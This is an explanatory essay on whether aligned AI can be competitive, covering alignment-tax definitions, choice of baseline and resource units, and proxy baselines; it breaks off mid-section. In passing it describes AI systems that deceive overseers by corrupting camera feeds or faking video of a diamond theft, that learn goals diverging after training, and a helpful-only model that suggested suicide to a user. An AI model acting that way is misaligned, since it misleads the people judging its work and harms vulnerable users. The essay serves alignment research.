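# Defining whether aligned AI is competitive: the choice of baseline and resource units

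## What it means for aligned AI to be competitive

In AI safety research, a technique for aligning AI is competitive if the AI it produces needs few extra resources and performs little worse compared with an AI built without it. Most of this literature calls an AI system aligned when it tries to do what the people it works for want. Paul Christiano, who had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI, gave that definition in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan. His stock example of a misaligned system is one that wants a great many paperclips while humanity wants to flourish. An alignment technique is any method for producing an aligned system. A common one is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge which of a model's outputs are better and a second model learns to predict those judgements. Further training then pushes the first model towards outputs that the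 second rates highly.

The unaligned AI in the comparison is whatever the developer would have had without the technique. It need not be hostile, and is often a language model that is awkward to use because it has only learned to predict text, not to help. Alignment also comes in degrees. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* describes one of OpenAI's own safety tests, in which misaligned outcomes fell from 18.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4% with its successor, GPT-6 Astra. Neither model is simply aligned or unaligned, so it is safest to read the two words as "with the technique" and "without it".

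Aligned AI has to be compared with unaligned AI on usefulness because safety alone is easy to achieve. Christiano's illustration is that anyone who wants to avoid building an unsafe AI can build a spreadsheet instead. A spreadsheet will never turn on its owner, but it can't design a drug or run a company. The comparison therefore measures how much usefulness a developer has to give up to get safety. Nobody would have a reason to deploy an unaligned system if an aligned one were just as useful, but if safety required giving up all usefulness, the only choice would be between unaligned AI and no AI.

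The alignment tax is the usual name for any loss of performance or extra cost caused by aligning a system. *Pop Culture Alignment Research and Taxes* credits the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and its popularity to Christiano. Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* counts any additional cost of aligning a system, whether in lost performance, development effort or time before deployment. Other papers use the term more narrowly. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) it means lost performance alone, and in *The Alignment Tax* (2026) it means a loss of variety. On 40% of the questions in the 2026 study, all ten answers sampled from an aligned model were the same, and a method that estimates a model's uncertainty from disagreement among its answers then did no better than chance. An ordinary accuracy score would not have shown this loss of variety.

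### Christiano's requirement and his reasons for it

In 2017 Christiano proposed that alignment researchers should aim for methods with minimal overhead. Ideally an aligned system would be as efficient and capable as the best AI anyone could build by any means. Its developers would need no extra engineering for each new domain and not much more data or computation, and they could use whatever machine learning methods worked best. He allowed some overhead, provided its share of the total shrinks towards zero as systems become more powerful. Not everyone who worries about AI risk shares this demanding standard. Christiano told Filan that his wish for AI that does things as effectively as any other AI was probably his biggest difference from Yudkowsky, for whom competitiveness is much less central.

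One of Christiano's two reasons concerns coordination. If an alignment technique makes a system noticeably slower or more expensive, a developer who adopts it alone sells a worse product than a rival who does not. In the interview, Christiano describes a company whose AI produces outputs that are valuable but also somewhat likely to lead to disaster. If the company declines to use them, it gives up value that competitors could take. The companies that accept the risk grow, and they end up steering events. To prevent this, everyone has to accept the disadvantage together. Regulation might achieve that within one country, with difficulty. It is harder between countries, since a government that holds back its own AI industry risks being overtaken by a less careful one. Christiano expects society to be willing to give up something for alignment, but he argues that researchers should reduce how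 much it has to give up, because coordination gets harder as that amount grows.

There is weak market evidence for the first step of this argument. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with stricter safeguards than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which were more widely adopted. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* cites this case with the caveat that the products also differed in other ways. Leike also notes that a tax discourages adoption even without a rival, because a weaker model is worth less to customers and every day of delay costs sales.

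Developers' own policies are better evidence. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that it had introduced one level of safeguards on its own at reasonable cost, but that the stronger measures in its earlier policy might be impossible without collective action. It also dropped its pledge to pause development if safety research fell too far behind. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Rodriguez's *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* recounts that OpenAI made a similar change in 2025, updating its safety framework to allow looser requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones.

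Coordination has proved as awkward as Christiano expected, even among people who say they want it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, called for slower progress in AI capabilities so that work on the risks could catch up. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business agreed with him within days. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, list competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump as obstacles. The law firm Holland & Knight also warns, in *AI Pacing Agreements*, that US antitrust law could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement between competitors to restrict output.

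All of this is about slowing down, a safety measure that takes a lot of calendar time. It shows Christiano's mechanism in an extreme case and leaves open how a developer would treat a disadvantage of, say, 5%. Developers do accept some delays alone. Rodriguez also reports that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in 2026 to tighten security and run more tests. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends going further, with a pause that one company starts by itself and ends if nobody follows. During the pause, its staff would move to alignment and product work.

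The loss from slowing down may also be smaller than it looks. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose roughly six months of models to learn from, and the gap might barely change. How uncompetitive the delay is therefore depends on the baseline. An American company would be six months behind where it would have been without the delay, but could keep nearly all of its lead over Chinese developers.

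Christiano's other reason for a strict standard is that researchers can recognise a plausibly competitive method fairly easily, since it adds little overhead and rules nothing out. It is much harder to judge how far short an uncompetitive method falls. For example, a proposal that works only if developers avoid some training technique is clearly not competitive in general. But whether the restriction adds 2% overhead or makes the whole project pointless depends on how important that technique turns out to be, which nobody knows yet. A strict standard keeps researchers from responding to this uncertainty by assuming that things will probably be fine. Christiano adds that a method that works with every foreseeable approach to AI is more likely to work with unforeseen ones.

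The standard may be stricter than a good outcome requires. Researchers could spend years looking for a method with almost no overhead when a moderate overhead would have been acceptable. If the ideal is unattainable, they may never prove that it is, and so may not know to stop. Christiano's answer is to start with the strict standard and relax it only after understanding why it fails. That seems reasonable for choosing research projects, but it is less helpful to someone who has a finished model and must decide whether a particular loss is small enough.

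### The four parts of a claim

The word "competitive" is too loose for that decision. In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Kokotajlo (2020) briefly searched posts on an online forum for alignment research and found that writers usually used the word to mean performance, sometimes cost, and sometimes both. He defined each kind of competitiveness relative to competing systems and added a third, date-competitiveness, which a system has if developers can create it as early as competing systems or not much later.

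A complete claim states that a technique is competitive with baseline B on performance measure P, within tolerance t, when resource R is held equal. The baseline is the unaligned system used for comparison, which might be a version built from the same ingredients, a rival's product or a system nobody has built. The performance measure is a test or a task. The tolerance is the largest performance shortfall or extra resource use that still counts as competitive.

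The resource is usually one of these:

- Compute is the calculation that a system consumes, both when developers train it and each time someone uses it.
- Data is the material a system learns from, such as text, recorded demonstrations or human ratings.
- Wall-clock time is the time that passes on the calendar between starting a project and having a working system. More staff or machines can shorten some of it and not the rest.
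- Human labour is the working time of researchers, engineers and the people who rate a model's outputs.

An invented example shows why a claim needs all four parts. A company trains an aligned model with 100 units of compute and 3,000 hours of human work. The model scores 77 out of 100 on a coding test and 60 on a mathematics test. An unaligned model made from the same ingredients, with the same compute but only 1,000 hours of human work, scores 80 on coding and 72 on mathematics. A rival's unaligned model, also trained with 100 units of compute, scores 90 on coding. If the company had used only 1,000 hours of human work on its aligned model, that model would have scored 68 on coding.

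| Baseline | Measure | Held equal | Tolerance | Aligned | Unaligned | Competitive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same ingredients | Coding | Compute | 5 points | 77 | 80 | Yes |
| Rival's model | Coding | Compute | 5 points | 77 | 90 | No |
| Same ingredients | Mathematics | Compute | 5 points | 60 | 72 | No |
| Same ingredients | Coding | Human labour | 5 points | 68 | 80 | No |
| Same ingredients | Coding | Compute | 2 points | 77 | 80 | No |

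Each of the lower rows differs from the top row in one part of the claim. Without the baseline column, the top two rows would contain the same claim with opposite answers. The same applies to each of the other three parts. The claim that the technique is competitive "on coding, at equal compute, within 5 points" is therefore neither true nor false until the baseline is specified.

The alignment tax on real models also varies with the performance measure. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* tests a method with adjustable alignment strength. Raising the strength from zero to 2 lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 82.22 to 65.50. It also raised the model's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids repeating common falsehoods, from 56.37 to 61.05. The alignment tax is therefore nearly 17 points on GSM8K and negative on TruthfulQA.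 The same setting lowered Llama 3.1-8B's GSM8K score by only about two points, so the tax on one model does not reliably predict the tax on another.

Fully specified claims are rare, but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains one. One of its thresholds is whether the company's models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and engineers "at competitive costs (i.e., within a factor of 5)". This threshold concerns the automation of research rather than alignment, but it specifies a baseline (the human workforce), a level of performance (full substitution), a resource (money) and a tolerance (a factor of 5), so a reader can dispute any of them.

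### Two directions of comparison

The table holds a resource fixed and compares performance. One can also hold performance fixed and compare resources. Write A(r) for the score that the aligned system reaches with an amount r of some resource, and B(r) for the score of the unaligned baseline. The first comparison gives a shortfall:

shortfall = B(r) − A(r)

For the second, find the amount r′ with which the aligned system matches the baseline, so that A(r′) = B(r). The overhead is the extra amount as a share of what the baseline used:

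overhead = r′/r − 1

In the invented example, the aligned model falls 3 points short on coding at 100 units of compute. If it needs 130 units to reach 80 points, its overhead is 30%. The gap between the two models sounds negligible when reported as 3 points, but not when reported as 30% more compute.

How much extra compute an aligned model needs to make up a shortfall in score depends on how quickly compute raises its score. If the model gains k points each time its compute doubles, making up d points requires an overhead of 2^(d/k) − 1. For a 3-point shortfall, the overhead is about 30% when k = 8, 100% when k = 3, and 700% when k = 1. A technique can therefore meet a tolerance set in points but miss one set as a percentage of compute, or the reverse.

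Leike prefers the second direction because it converts more directly into a sum of money. He measures how much more compute an aligned model needs, at the time of use, to recover the performance it lost. If it has to produce two answers every time and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks, he puts the tax at 40%. That figure is right if the four answers come on top of a failed first attempt, but if the first attempt is one of the four, the extra compute is only 30%. The calculation therefore needs to state how much compute the baseline would have used anyway.

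Sometimes no amount of the resource closes the gap. If an aligned model refuses a whole class of legitimate requests, more compute will not make it answer them, so no finite overhead makes up its shortfall on those tasks. An aligned model can also be ahead of an unaligned one. People who compared outputs for OpenAI preferred InstructGPT, an early model trained with human feedback, to the unaligned GPT-3, although the InstructGPT model had 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and GPT-3 had 175 billion. Leike thinks most customers would still prefer InstructGPT to a base model of similar size even if the base model could use a lot of extra compute for each answer. However, the first version of InstructGPT got worse at some standard tests of question answering and translation during its alignment training.

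## Which unaligned system to compare with

People who ask whether aligned AI is competitive have compared it with five different things:

- The same-ingredients baseline is the system that a developer would get from its own algorithms, data and hardware by leaving out the alignment technique. Christiano (2017), in *Scalable AI control*, calls it the benchmark. It exists only if someone trains it.
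- The best-possible baseline is Christiano's ideal from 2017, the best AI that anyone could build at the time by any means. Nobody knows what it would look like.
- The rival baseline is the best system that competing developers have built. Kokotajlo defines competitiveness this way. These systems exist, although outsiders can't always test them.
- The corner-cutting baseline is what a project would build if it had the same ideas and similar computing power but took every available shortcut. It comes from Yudkowsky (2017), in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, and is hypothetical. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.)
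- The use-based standard is the set of jobs that people want advanced AI to do. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, asks whether an aligned AI could do them, and names no competing system.

### The same ingredients without the technique

In his slides, Christiano compares a "benchmark AI" with an "aligned analog" that uses the same ingredients. The analog must be aligned and nearly as efficient as the benchmark, and must remain so as the ingredients improve. Without that last condition, a method could qualify even if it worked only for today's weaker systems.

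His worked example starts from an algorithm for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward. A human expert uses the algorithm to train a weak agent. The expert and the agent then work together and think for longer, so they find better decisions than the agent would alone. Those decisions help train a stronger agent, and the process repeats. The learning algorithm can be replaced, so a better one would improve both the benchmark and the aligned analog. The method works only if the expert and agent together outperform the agent alone in every round while remaining aligned.

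The two systems share everything except the alignment technique, so any difference between them comes from the technique. The comparison doesn't measure the quality of what they share, so a developer with outdated algorithms can easily pass against an equally outdated unaligned benchmark.

Christiano also warns that each possible AI poses a different problem. A method that aligns a reinforcement learner with few extra resources may need many more for another kind of system, or not work at all. He wanted aligned versions of whatever AI systems turn out to work, so showing that a method is competitive for one set of ingredients is only a first step.

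### A benchmark with three trained parts

In March 2018 Christiano described one benchmark in enough detail to show where an aligned version would have to differ. He finds it useful to have a particular algorithm in mind, so that he can work out how it would cause trouble and then look for a safer variant. This one trains three parts side by side:

- A generative model predicts what the system will observe after a given sequence of actions. It learns to assign as much probability as possible to the observations that really followed the system's past actions.
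- A reward function predicts how highly people would score a sequence of actions and its predicted observations. It learns from people's scores for the sequences that look most promising to the system.
- A policy suggests the next action, and a value function estimates how well things will go from there. They learn roughly as in AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. A tree search tries out many sequences of actions. The policy then learns to predict the best action the search found, and the value function learns to predict the search's estimate of how good it is.

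When the system runs, the search uses the policy to propose promising actions, the generative model to predict their consequences, and the reward function to score them. Christiano thought it plausible that such a system could decisively outcompete humans if its networks were very powerful.

He also thought it would be unsafe. People see only predicted observations, so they score how things look. Corrupting a camera can earn as good a score as making things go well, and is often easier. Once the plans are too complicated to follow, people can't tell whether things are going well or the camera has been corrupted. The system might, for example, cooperate with an outside attacker who tampers with the camera. The policy and value function could also learn goals that earn good scores in training but lead to something quite different later. The reward function may also give very high scores to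 bad outcomes unlike any in its training data.

An aligned version needs a safer substitute for each part. For the reward function, Christiano's research programme includes amplification, in which a person works with AI assistants to judge plans they could not judge alone. For the policy and value function, it includes training for reliability, such as searching for inputs that make the model misbehave and training on those. The generative model needs a counterpart that reveals what is causing the predicted observations, because even a perfect prediction of a camera's picture won't show that someone has tampered with the camera.

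The aligned version's competitiveness depends on three conditions. Its predictions have to be about as accurate as those of the original generative model. Its assisted judges have to recognise good plans without much more computation or human time than simple scoring takes. And the training that removes bad behaviour has to leave the policy nearly as capable as before. Christiano claimed only that his research had a chance of producing an AI that did nothing terrible and was nearly as good as the benchmark. He had not yet defined the bad behaviour that training was supposed to remove.

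With a benchmark this specific, researchers can trace a shortfall to a particular part, but developers may build a different kind of system. The most widely used AI systems since 2018 have been large language models, most of which do not plan by searching over predicted observations. An aligned system could have matched Christiano's benchmark and still been uncompetitive with them.

### An aligned system that contains its own baseline

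*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is about how to find out what lies behind predicted observations. Its example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A predictor takes in the camera's view and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video that would follow. A search then picks the actions whose video people would rate most highly.

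If the actions let a thief swap the diamond for a convincing fake, the video will still look fine. But the predictor could hardly have predicted that video correctly without somehow representing the swap. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a second output to the same network, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Training the reporter to answer honestly is hard because a reporter that gives the answer a person would give after watching the video scores as well as an honest one on every example where people can tell what happened.

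In this arrangement, the aligned system contains the unaligned system's main component, the predictor. Developers train the predictor as they would if they had no interest in alignment, so its predictions are as good as the baseline's. The overhead is the resources used by the added reporter. In an example from the online discussion of the report, the reporter uses 10% as many resources as the predictor. Doubling the reporter's resource use would then raise the overhead only to 20%.

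Changing the predictor could reduce performance far more. One reader proposed rewarding it for using concepts that humans already understand, which would make it easier to question. The reply was that the most efficient way to predict the world may use concepts foreign to humans. A predictor without them might do much worse, and a developer who didn't impose the restriction would then have an advantage.

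Christiano and colleagues count a solution as competitive only if it uses just slightly more computation than training the unaligned benchmark. This requirement rules out one otherwise attractive proposal, in which AI assistants do science fast enough to teach people everything the predictor knows, so that people can recognise any trick. A network may pick up knowledge in training with much less computation than anyone would need to explain it. They imagine a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second model could take far more computation to train.

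That counterexample depends on the baseline. With no limit on computation, the assistants could keep working until people had caught up. When a reader asked whether the problem was solved for someone who didn't care how many resources the solution used, Christiano guessed the proposal would fail anyway but said this was less obvious.

The vault example also shows how a poor performance measure can make an alignment tax appear where none exists. Suppose people rate only the videos. An unaligned system that fakes a perfect video will outscore an aligned one that honestly reports a theft. Yet the aligned system has lost no useful ability, and the diamond's owner would much prefer it. A comparison with any unaligned baseline should therefore measure what happened in the vault, which is hard to observe.

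### Whose ingredients count

If the baseline is built from the same ingredients, someone has to decide whose ingredients to include. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI risk, pressed Christiano on this in an online discussion. Dai doubted that aligned AI could match unaligned AI at all, arguing that a system with complex human values at its core is harder to design, maintain and secure than one with a simple goal. Dai accepted that efficient aligned AIs almost certainly exist among possible designs, but expected them to take far more resources to build, for many messy reasons.

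Christiano answered that he was looking for a way to transform an arbitrary AI into an aligned one. Dai objected that no transformation could work for every AI with only a fixed amount of extra effort. Christiano then restated the goal more carefully, in terms of a research programme that might produce powerful AI, such as one that looks for better neural networks and training algorithms and runs them on ever more hardware. He wanted a recipe for turning the programme's intermediate products (its hardware, type of model and algorithms) into an aligned AI competitive with whatever the programme would have produced. The extra effort could grow, as long as it grew more slowly than the programme's own effort.

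Christiano suspected such recipes exist for some programmes and not for others. Showing a programme had none would also be useful, because it might persuade people to treat that programme with care. Dai thought people would just assume there was another way to build a competitive aligned AI. Christiano replied that it would be enough if they agreed this particular programme was dangerous. They could then switch to another, or carry on and accept that other precautions were necessary.

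Dai's main objection was that even if programmes A and B each have a recipe, someone could combine their products into a more efficient unaligned AI for which no recipe exists. There could also be a recipe for the combination but none for A or B alone. Dai concluded that a meaningful claim has to treat the entire world as a single research programme.

A little algebra shows how much the two separate recipes are worth. Write U(X) for the best score an unaligned system can reach with ingredients X at some fixed cost, and L(X) for the best score an aligned system can reach. A recipe with tolerance t guarantees that L(A) ≥ U(A) − t, and similarly for B. If extra ingredients never hurt, a developer with both sets can at least use the recipe for the better one:

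L(A+B) ≥ max(U(A), U(B)) − t

The shortfall for the combination therefore has an upper limit:

U(A+B) − L(A+B) ≤ t + [U(A+B) − max(U(A), U(B))]

The square bracket contains the unaligned system's gain from combining the programmes. Suppose the unaligned system scores 70 with A alone, 75 with B alone, and 95 with both. If each recipe loses at most 2 points, the aligned system could still be as much as 22 points behind on the combination. The larger the gain from combining programmes, the less the separate recipes guarantee; they are nearly sufficient when it is small.

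Christiano's 2018 benchmark shows why a combination of techniques needs to be examined as well as its parts. A generative model by itself only makes predictions, and AlphaZero's search does no harm when the rules of chess determine what counts as winning. When the two are combined with scores from people who see only predicted observations, the resulting system searches for ways to look good. Its worst problem was absent from the separate parts, but that doesn't prove there is no recipe for aligning the combination.

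Christiano replied that he hoped to get technique A working, then B, then A+B, and so on. He would decide what to work on first based on evidence about which combinations people were likely to deploy. He expected that a method that could handle A and B separately could often handle A+B, though some interactions would certainly create new problems. He added that the plan had little chance without new ideas that apply across many techniques.

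This is a sensible way to organise research, because ten techniques can be used alone or together in 1,023 ways, and most of those will never matter. It is weaker as an answer to Dai, because Christiano accepts that separate recipes don't guarantee a combined one, and there is little evidence for his expectation about "many cases".

But Dai's conclusion seems too strong. A+B can compete only if someone has both A and B. If one company keeps A secret and another keeps B secret, neither can build A+B until it buys, steals or rediscovers what the other has. The relevant programme is everything a single developer has access to, meaning its own secrets plus whatever is public. That is close to the entire world's research when researchers publish nearly everything, but it can be much smaller when companies keep secrets.

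### Baselines from outside the laboratory

Treating the world as one programme turns the same-ingredients baseline into the best-possible one. Finding one better unaligned system is enough to show that a technique fails this test, but showing that it passes is much harder, because nobody can examine every AI that someone could have built. In practice, researchers have to rely on Christiano's signs that a method is plausibly competitive.

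Some people want aligned AI to do even better than that. According to Dai, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was trying to beat unaligned AI to prevent it from rapidly improving itself. Dai suggested that some people there chose this goal because they were pessimistic about what would happen if aligned AI only matched unaligned AI.

Comparing with rivals is more practical, because a customer can do it, at least for products on sale. Kokotajlo treats performance-competitiveness as a matter of degree, where a system that beats every competing system at the relevant tasks is very competitive and one that is almost as good as the best of them is less so. But commercial rivals have usually had some alignment training themselves, so the result combines the effects of both companies' alignment techniques with every other difference between the companies. A rival's new release can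 also raise the baseline and make an aligned system uncompetitive, even though neither the system nor its alignment technique has changed.

Yudkowsky compares two projects with the same ideas and resources but assumes a far more reckless competitor. One project builds an aligned advanced AI, hurrying where it can while keeping its chance of success above 25%. The other takes every possible shortcut and produces an unaligned superintelligence with no limits on what it may do. Yudkowsky argues that the careful project takes longer because it needs extra code and testing and can't do everything the fastest way. He puts the delay at 50% or two years, whichever is less.

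Comparing against the corner-cutting baseline includes everything a developer loses by being careful throughout a project, while a same-ingredients comparison can isolate one technique. Suppose a new training method makes a model safer without reducing its performance. The method would pass the same-ingredients test, but the company using it might still be a year behind a reckless competitor because it also runs long safety tests and restricts what the model can do. Real competitors probably fall between these two companies. They take some shortcuts but have customers, regulators and reputations to worry about, so the corner-cutting baseline is likely to make aligned AI look less competitive than it would be in practice.

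Hubinger calls an AI performance-competitive if it would fill the economic niches that people want AGI to fill, so his definition doesn't name a competitor. He deals separately with whether a team could train the AI without losing its lead. In imitative amplification, one of his 11 proposals, a person answers questions with help from a model, the model learns to imitate the person's assisted answers, and the process repeats with the improved model. With unlimited training, the model's answers would approach those of an enormous tree of people consulting one another.

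Hubinger therefore asks what such a tree of people could do. If they can always break a hard task into easier ones, the model should be able to do what people want from it, but it will fail if some important tasks need flashes of insight that the tree can't reproduce. He also expects imitating human language to be a competitive way to train general decision-making, but not fine motor control. So the proposal could pass if customers mainly want advice and analysis, and fail if they mainly want robots.

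He also notes that reinforcement learning may need far more resources than simple language modelling, but that this difference is irrelevant if only reinforcement learning can produce powerful AI. More generally, an aligned system isn't uncompetitive just because it needs more resources than an unaligned system that can't do the job.

The uses don't have to be commercial. Hubinger also wants safe AI to reduce the risk of catastrophe, for instance by helping with alignment research. In the discussion between Christiano and Dai, another participant wanted to build only the minimum AI that could stabilise the world situation, and then use the extra time to work out what to do next. An AI for that purpose could be far behind the best unaligned system at most tasks and still be good enough.

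A use-based standard works best when a job has fixed criteria for success. For example, how accurate a translated manual needs to be doesn't depend on what other translators can do. In share trading or cyberdefence, however, success depends on the opponent, and an AI that protected a network last year may be useless against this year's attackers. Doing those jobs means keeping up with rivals, so Hubinger's standard leads to much the same conclusion as Kokotajlo's.

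### Two laboratories, five verdicts

An invented example shows how far the verdicts can differ. Two laboratories, Heron and Kestrel, work in separate markets, and each has an aligned model that scores 80 on the same test. Each model counts as competitive if it needs at most 10% more compute than the baseline to reach that score.

Heron's aligned model needs 105 units of compute. The same model built without the alignment technique would need 100, so the overhead is 5%. But Heron has a rival with better algorithms, whose unaligned model needs only 50 units. Kestrel's aligned model needs 52 units, and its unaligned version would need 40, so its overhead is 30%. Kestrel has better algorithms than its rivals, the closest of which needs 80 units.

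The other baselines require a few more assumptions. Taking every shortcut would save each laboratory a tenth of the compute its own unaligned version needs. (Yudkowsky measures the delay in time, but this example uses compute throughout so that only the baseline changes.) The best AI that anyone could build would need 42 units in Heron's market and 26 in Kestrel's. Customers in both markets are satisfied with a score of 80 and can afford up to 120 units of compute.

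| Baseline | Compute needed in Heron's case | Heron's overhead | Heron passes? | Compute needed in Kestrel's case | Kestrel's overhead | Kestrel passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same ingredients | 100 | 5% | Yes | 40 | 30% | No |
| Best possible | 42 | 150% | No | 26 | 100% | No |
| Best rival | 50 | 110% | No | 80 | −35% | Yes |
| Corner-cutting | 90 | 17% | No | 36 | 44% | No |
| Uses | Up to 120 allowed | – | Yes | Up to 120 allowed | – | Yes |

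Neither laboratory could have passed the best-possible test, because each failed at least one of the other tests. The best possible AI needs no more compute than the laboratory's own unaligned version or its rival's model, since someone could build either of those. The overhead against the best possible AI is at least as large as the overhead against either of them, so a technique that passes the best-possible test at a given tolerance also passes the same-ingredients and rival tests at that tolerance.

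The comparison with a rival also combines two separate effects, which a short formula pulls apart:

aligned / rival = (aligned / own unaligned) × (own unaligned / rival)

For Heron this is 1.05 × 2 = 2.1, where the factor of 1.05 comes from alignment and the factor of 2 from weaker algorithms. If Heron dropped the technique, it would still need twice as much compute as its rival. For Kestrel the calculation is 1.3 × 0.5 = 0.65. Its alignment technique increases the compute it needs by 30%, but its better algorithms halve it, so Kestrel still needs less compute than its rival.

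Kestrel may not pass for long, because it stays within the 10% tolerance only while the best rival needs at least about 47 units. If rivals halve the compute they need each year and Kestrel does not improve, they will reach that point in about nine months. If Kestrel publishes its algorithms, a rival can build the 40-unit unaligned version immediately, and the 30% overhead becomes a disadvantage in the market. A laboratory's lead over its rivals is therefore weak evidence of whether other developers could use its alignment technique and stay competitive.

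### Matching the baseline to the question

Researchers should use the same-ingredients baseline to find out whether a technique makes a system less competitive. By that measure, Heron's technique is better than Kestrel's, even though Heron's product is weaker. A rival baseline would make Kestrel's technique look better because Kestrel has good algorithms. A corner-cutting baseline would count testing and other precautions against the technique, even though the laboratory might have taken them anyway.

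Whether developers will adopt a technique depends on more than one comparison. A developer can ask what it would gain by leaving the technique out, comparing its system with an unaligned one built from its own ingredients. Christiano predicts an incentive to "skimp" on alignment whenever the aligned version falls short. For Heron that incentive is small, since it would save only 5 of its 105 units. Kestrel would save 12 of its 52 units, or 23%, but it can forgo that saving because of its lead, which the comparison with the rival baseline measures. A developer also has less reason to remove the technique if both versions do everything customers want at a price they will pay.

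Whether aligned AI will keep its influence over the future depends on how it compares with another baseline, the strongest unaligned AI that someone will actually deploy. Christiano and colleagues imagine AI systems that keep people safe and gather influence on their behalf while people take their time deciding what they want. This requires the aligned AI to be about as capable as any unaligned AI seeking power at the same time. If no AI can gain lasting influence, an aligned AI loses nothing by failing to gain it. Today's best rival is a poor guide to what will be deployed if rivals are improving quickly. The best-possible baseline is a more cautious substitute, and the corner-cutting baseline is useful if the main danger is a reckless project that finishes first.

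Equal scores may not be enough to keep that influence. Dai worried that aligned AIs would have to wait for slow humans to settle difficult questions, such as how an AI can safely improve itself or merge with another AI. Unaligned AIs would have no reason to agree to wait, and could go ahead without them. Another participant answered that an unaligned AI might also have complicated goals and need just as long to work out what it wanted. Neither had evidence from real systems. But if Dai is right, an aligned AI could match the baseline on every test of ability and still fall behind, because the tests would not measure the delay.

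Heron's technique could matter more for this purpose than Heron's model. If the rival adopted it at the same 5% overhead, the rival's aligned model would need 52.5 units, half as much as Heron's, and the strongest AI in that market would then be aligned. The overhead might differ on the rival's algorithms, though, so someone would have to test the technique on those too.

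## How to measure against an unaligned system nobody has built

In the example of Heron and Kestrel, each laboratory knew how much compute the unaligned version of its model would need. Real developers seldom know this, because finding out means training the model a second time without the alignment technique. Training even a small model twice takes a lot of compute. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several versions of a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, and each took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. The largest commercial models need far more, and a company with enough compute for another training run would usually rather use it to train a better model.

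Money alone wouldn't solve the problem, because the training that aligns a model also makes it useful. A language model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. Developers then use post-training to teach it to hold a conversation, follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. The model learns from people who rate its answers, and they may reward both a clear explanation of tax law and a refusal to help build a bomb. Skipping post-training would remove the clear explanations along with the refusals. A developer with no interest in safety would still want the explanations, so its model would go through some kind of post-training too.

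Someone therefore has to decide which part of post-training counts as the alignment technique. Christiano's definition of an aligned AI, one that tries to do what people want, doesn't settle this. Under that definition, teaching a model to follow instructions already makes it partly aligned, and few customers would buy a model without that training.

Nobody has built the same-ingredients baseline, so researchers measure a proxy baseline, a real model that stands in for it. They can choose from four main kinds.

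### The pretrained model

The cheapest proxy is the model as it stood at the end of pretraining. The developer already has it, and its size, pretraining data and pretraining compute are exactly those of the aligned model. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the alignment tax with this baseline. If Φ(θ) is the score of a model with parameters θ on a set of general tests, then

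tax = Φ(θ_pre) − Φ(θ_safe)

where θ_pre stands for the parameters after pretraining and θ_safe for the parameters after safety training. A positive tax is a loss of ability and a negative tax is a gain.

This subtraction measures the effects of all training after pretraining, not just safety training. A pretrained model may respond to a question with three more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. It will do badly on any test that requires it to follow instructions, so safety training will appear to have made the aligned model more capable. People's preference for InstructGPT over the much larger GPT-3 came from a comparison of this kind. The comparison is fairer on multiple-choice tests of knowledge, which don't require conversation.

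In their experiments, Sun and colleagues use a different baseline from the one in their definition. They start with versions of Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B that already follow instructions, and give them further safety training on 10,000 examples. They measure the tax as the drop in each model's scores after this training. When Llama learned by imitating example answers, its score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 67.3 to 57.1, a tax of about 10 points. Its score on a test of helpful, honest and harmless answers rose from 86.6 to 87.9, a tax of −1.3 points.

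The baseline in these experiments is more useful than the one in the definition, but it can only be used to measure how much ability a model loses from additional safety training. Llama and Qwen had already received some safety training from their developers. If that training reduced their abilities, the loss is present both before and after the additional training, so comparing the two doesn't reveal it.

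### A model trained only to be helpful

A helpful-only model follows instructions and has not been trained to refuse harmful ones. It comes closest to what a company with no interest in safety would sell. It shares the aligned model's pretraining and usually much of its post-training. AI companies build such models for testing, because refusals can hide what a model can do.

Making an unaligned baseline can involve adding training as well as removing safety data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that OpenAI made a helpful-only version of GPT-4o by removing safety-related questions and refusals from the post-training data, then training the model with a reward for answering every query. An ordinary unaligned model would not have had this added training, which could distort a comparison in either direction. For example, it could make the model more forthcoming,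 or teach it to guess when it should admit that it doesn't know.

The helpful-only GPT-4o was also far from generally misaligned. It gave misaligned answers in 7% of OpenAI's evaluation, and these came from a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. A comparison with a model like this can show how much making an AI refuse harmful requests would reduce its competitiveness, but not how much aligning an AI that was pursuing goals of its own would.

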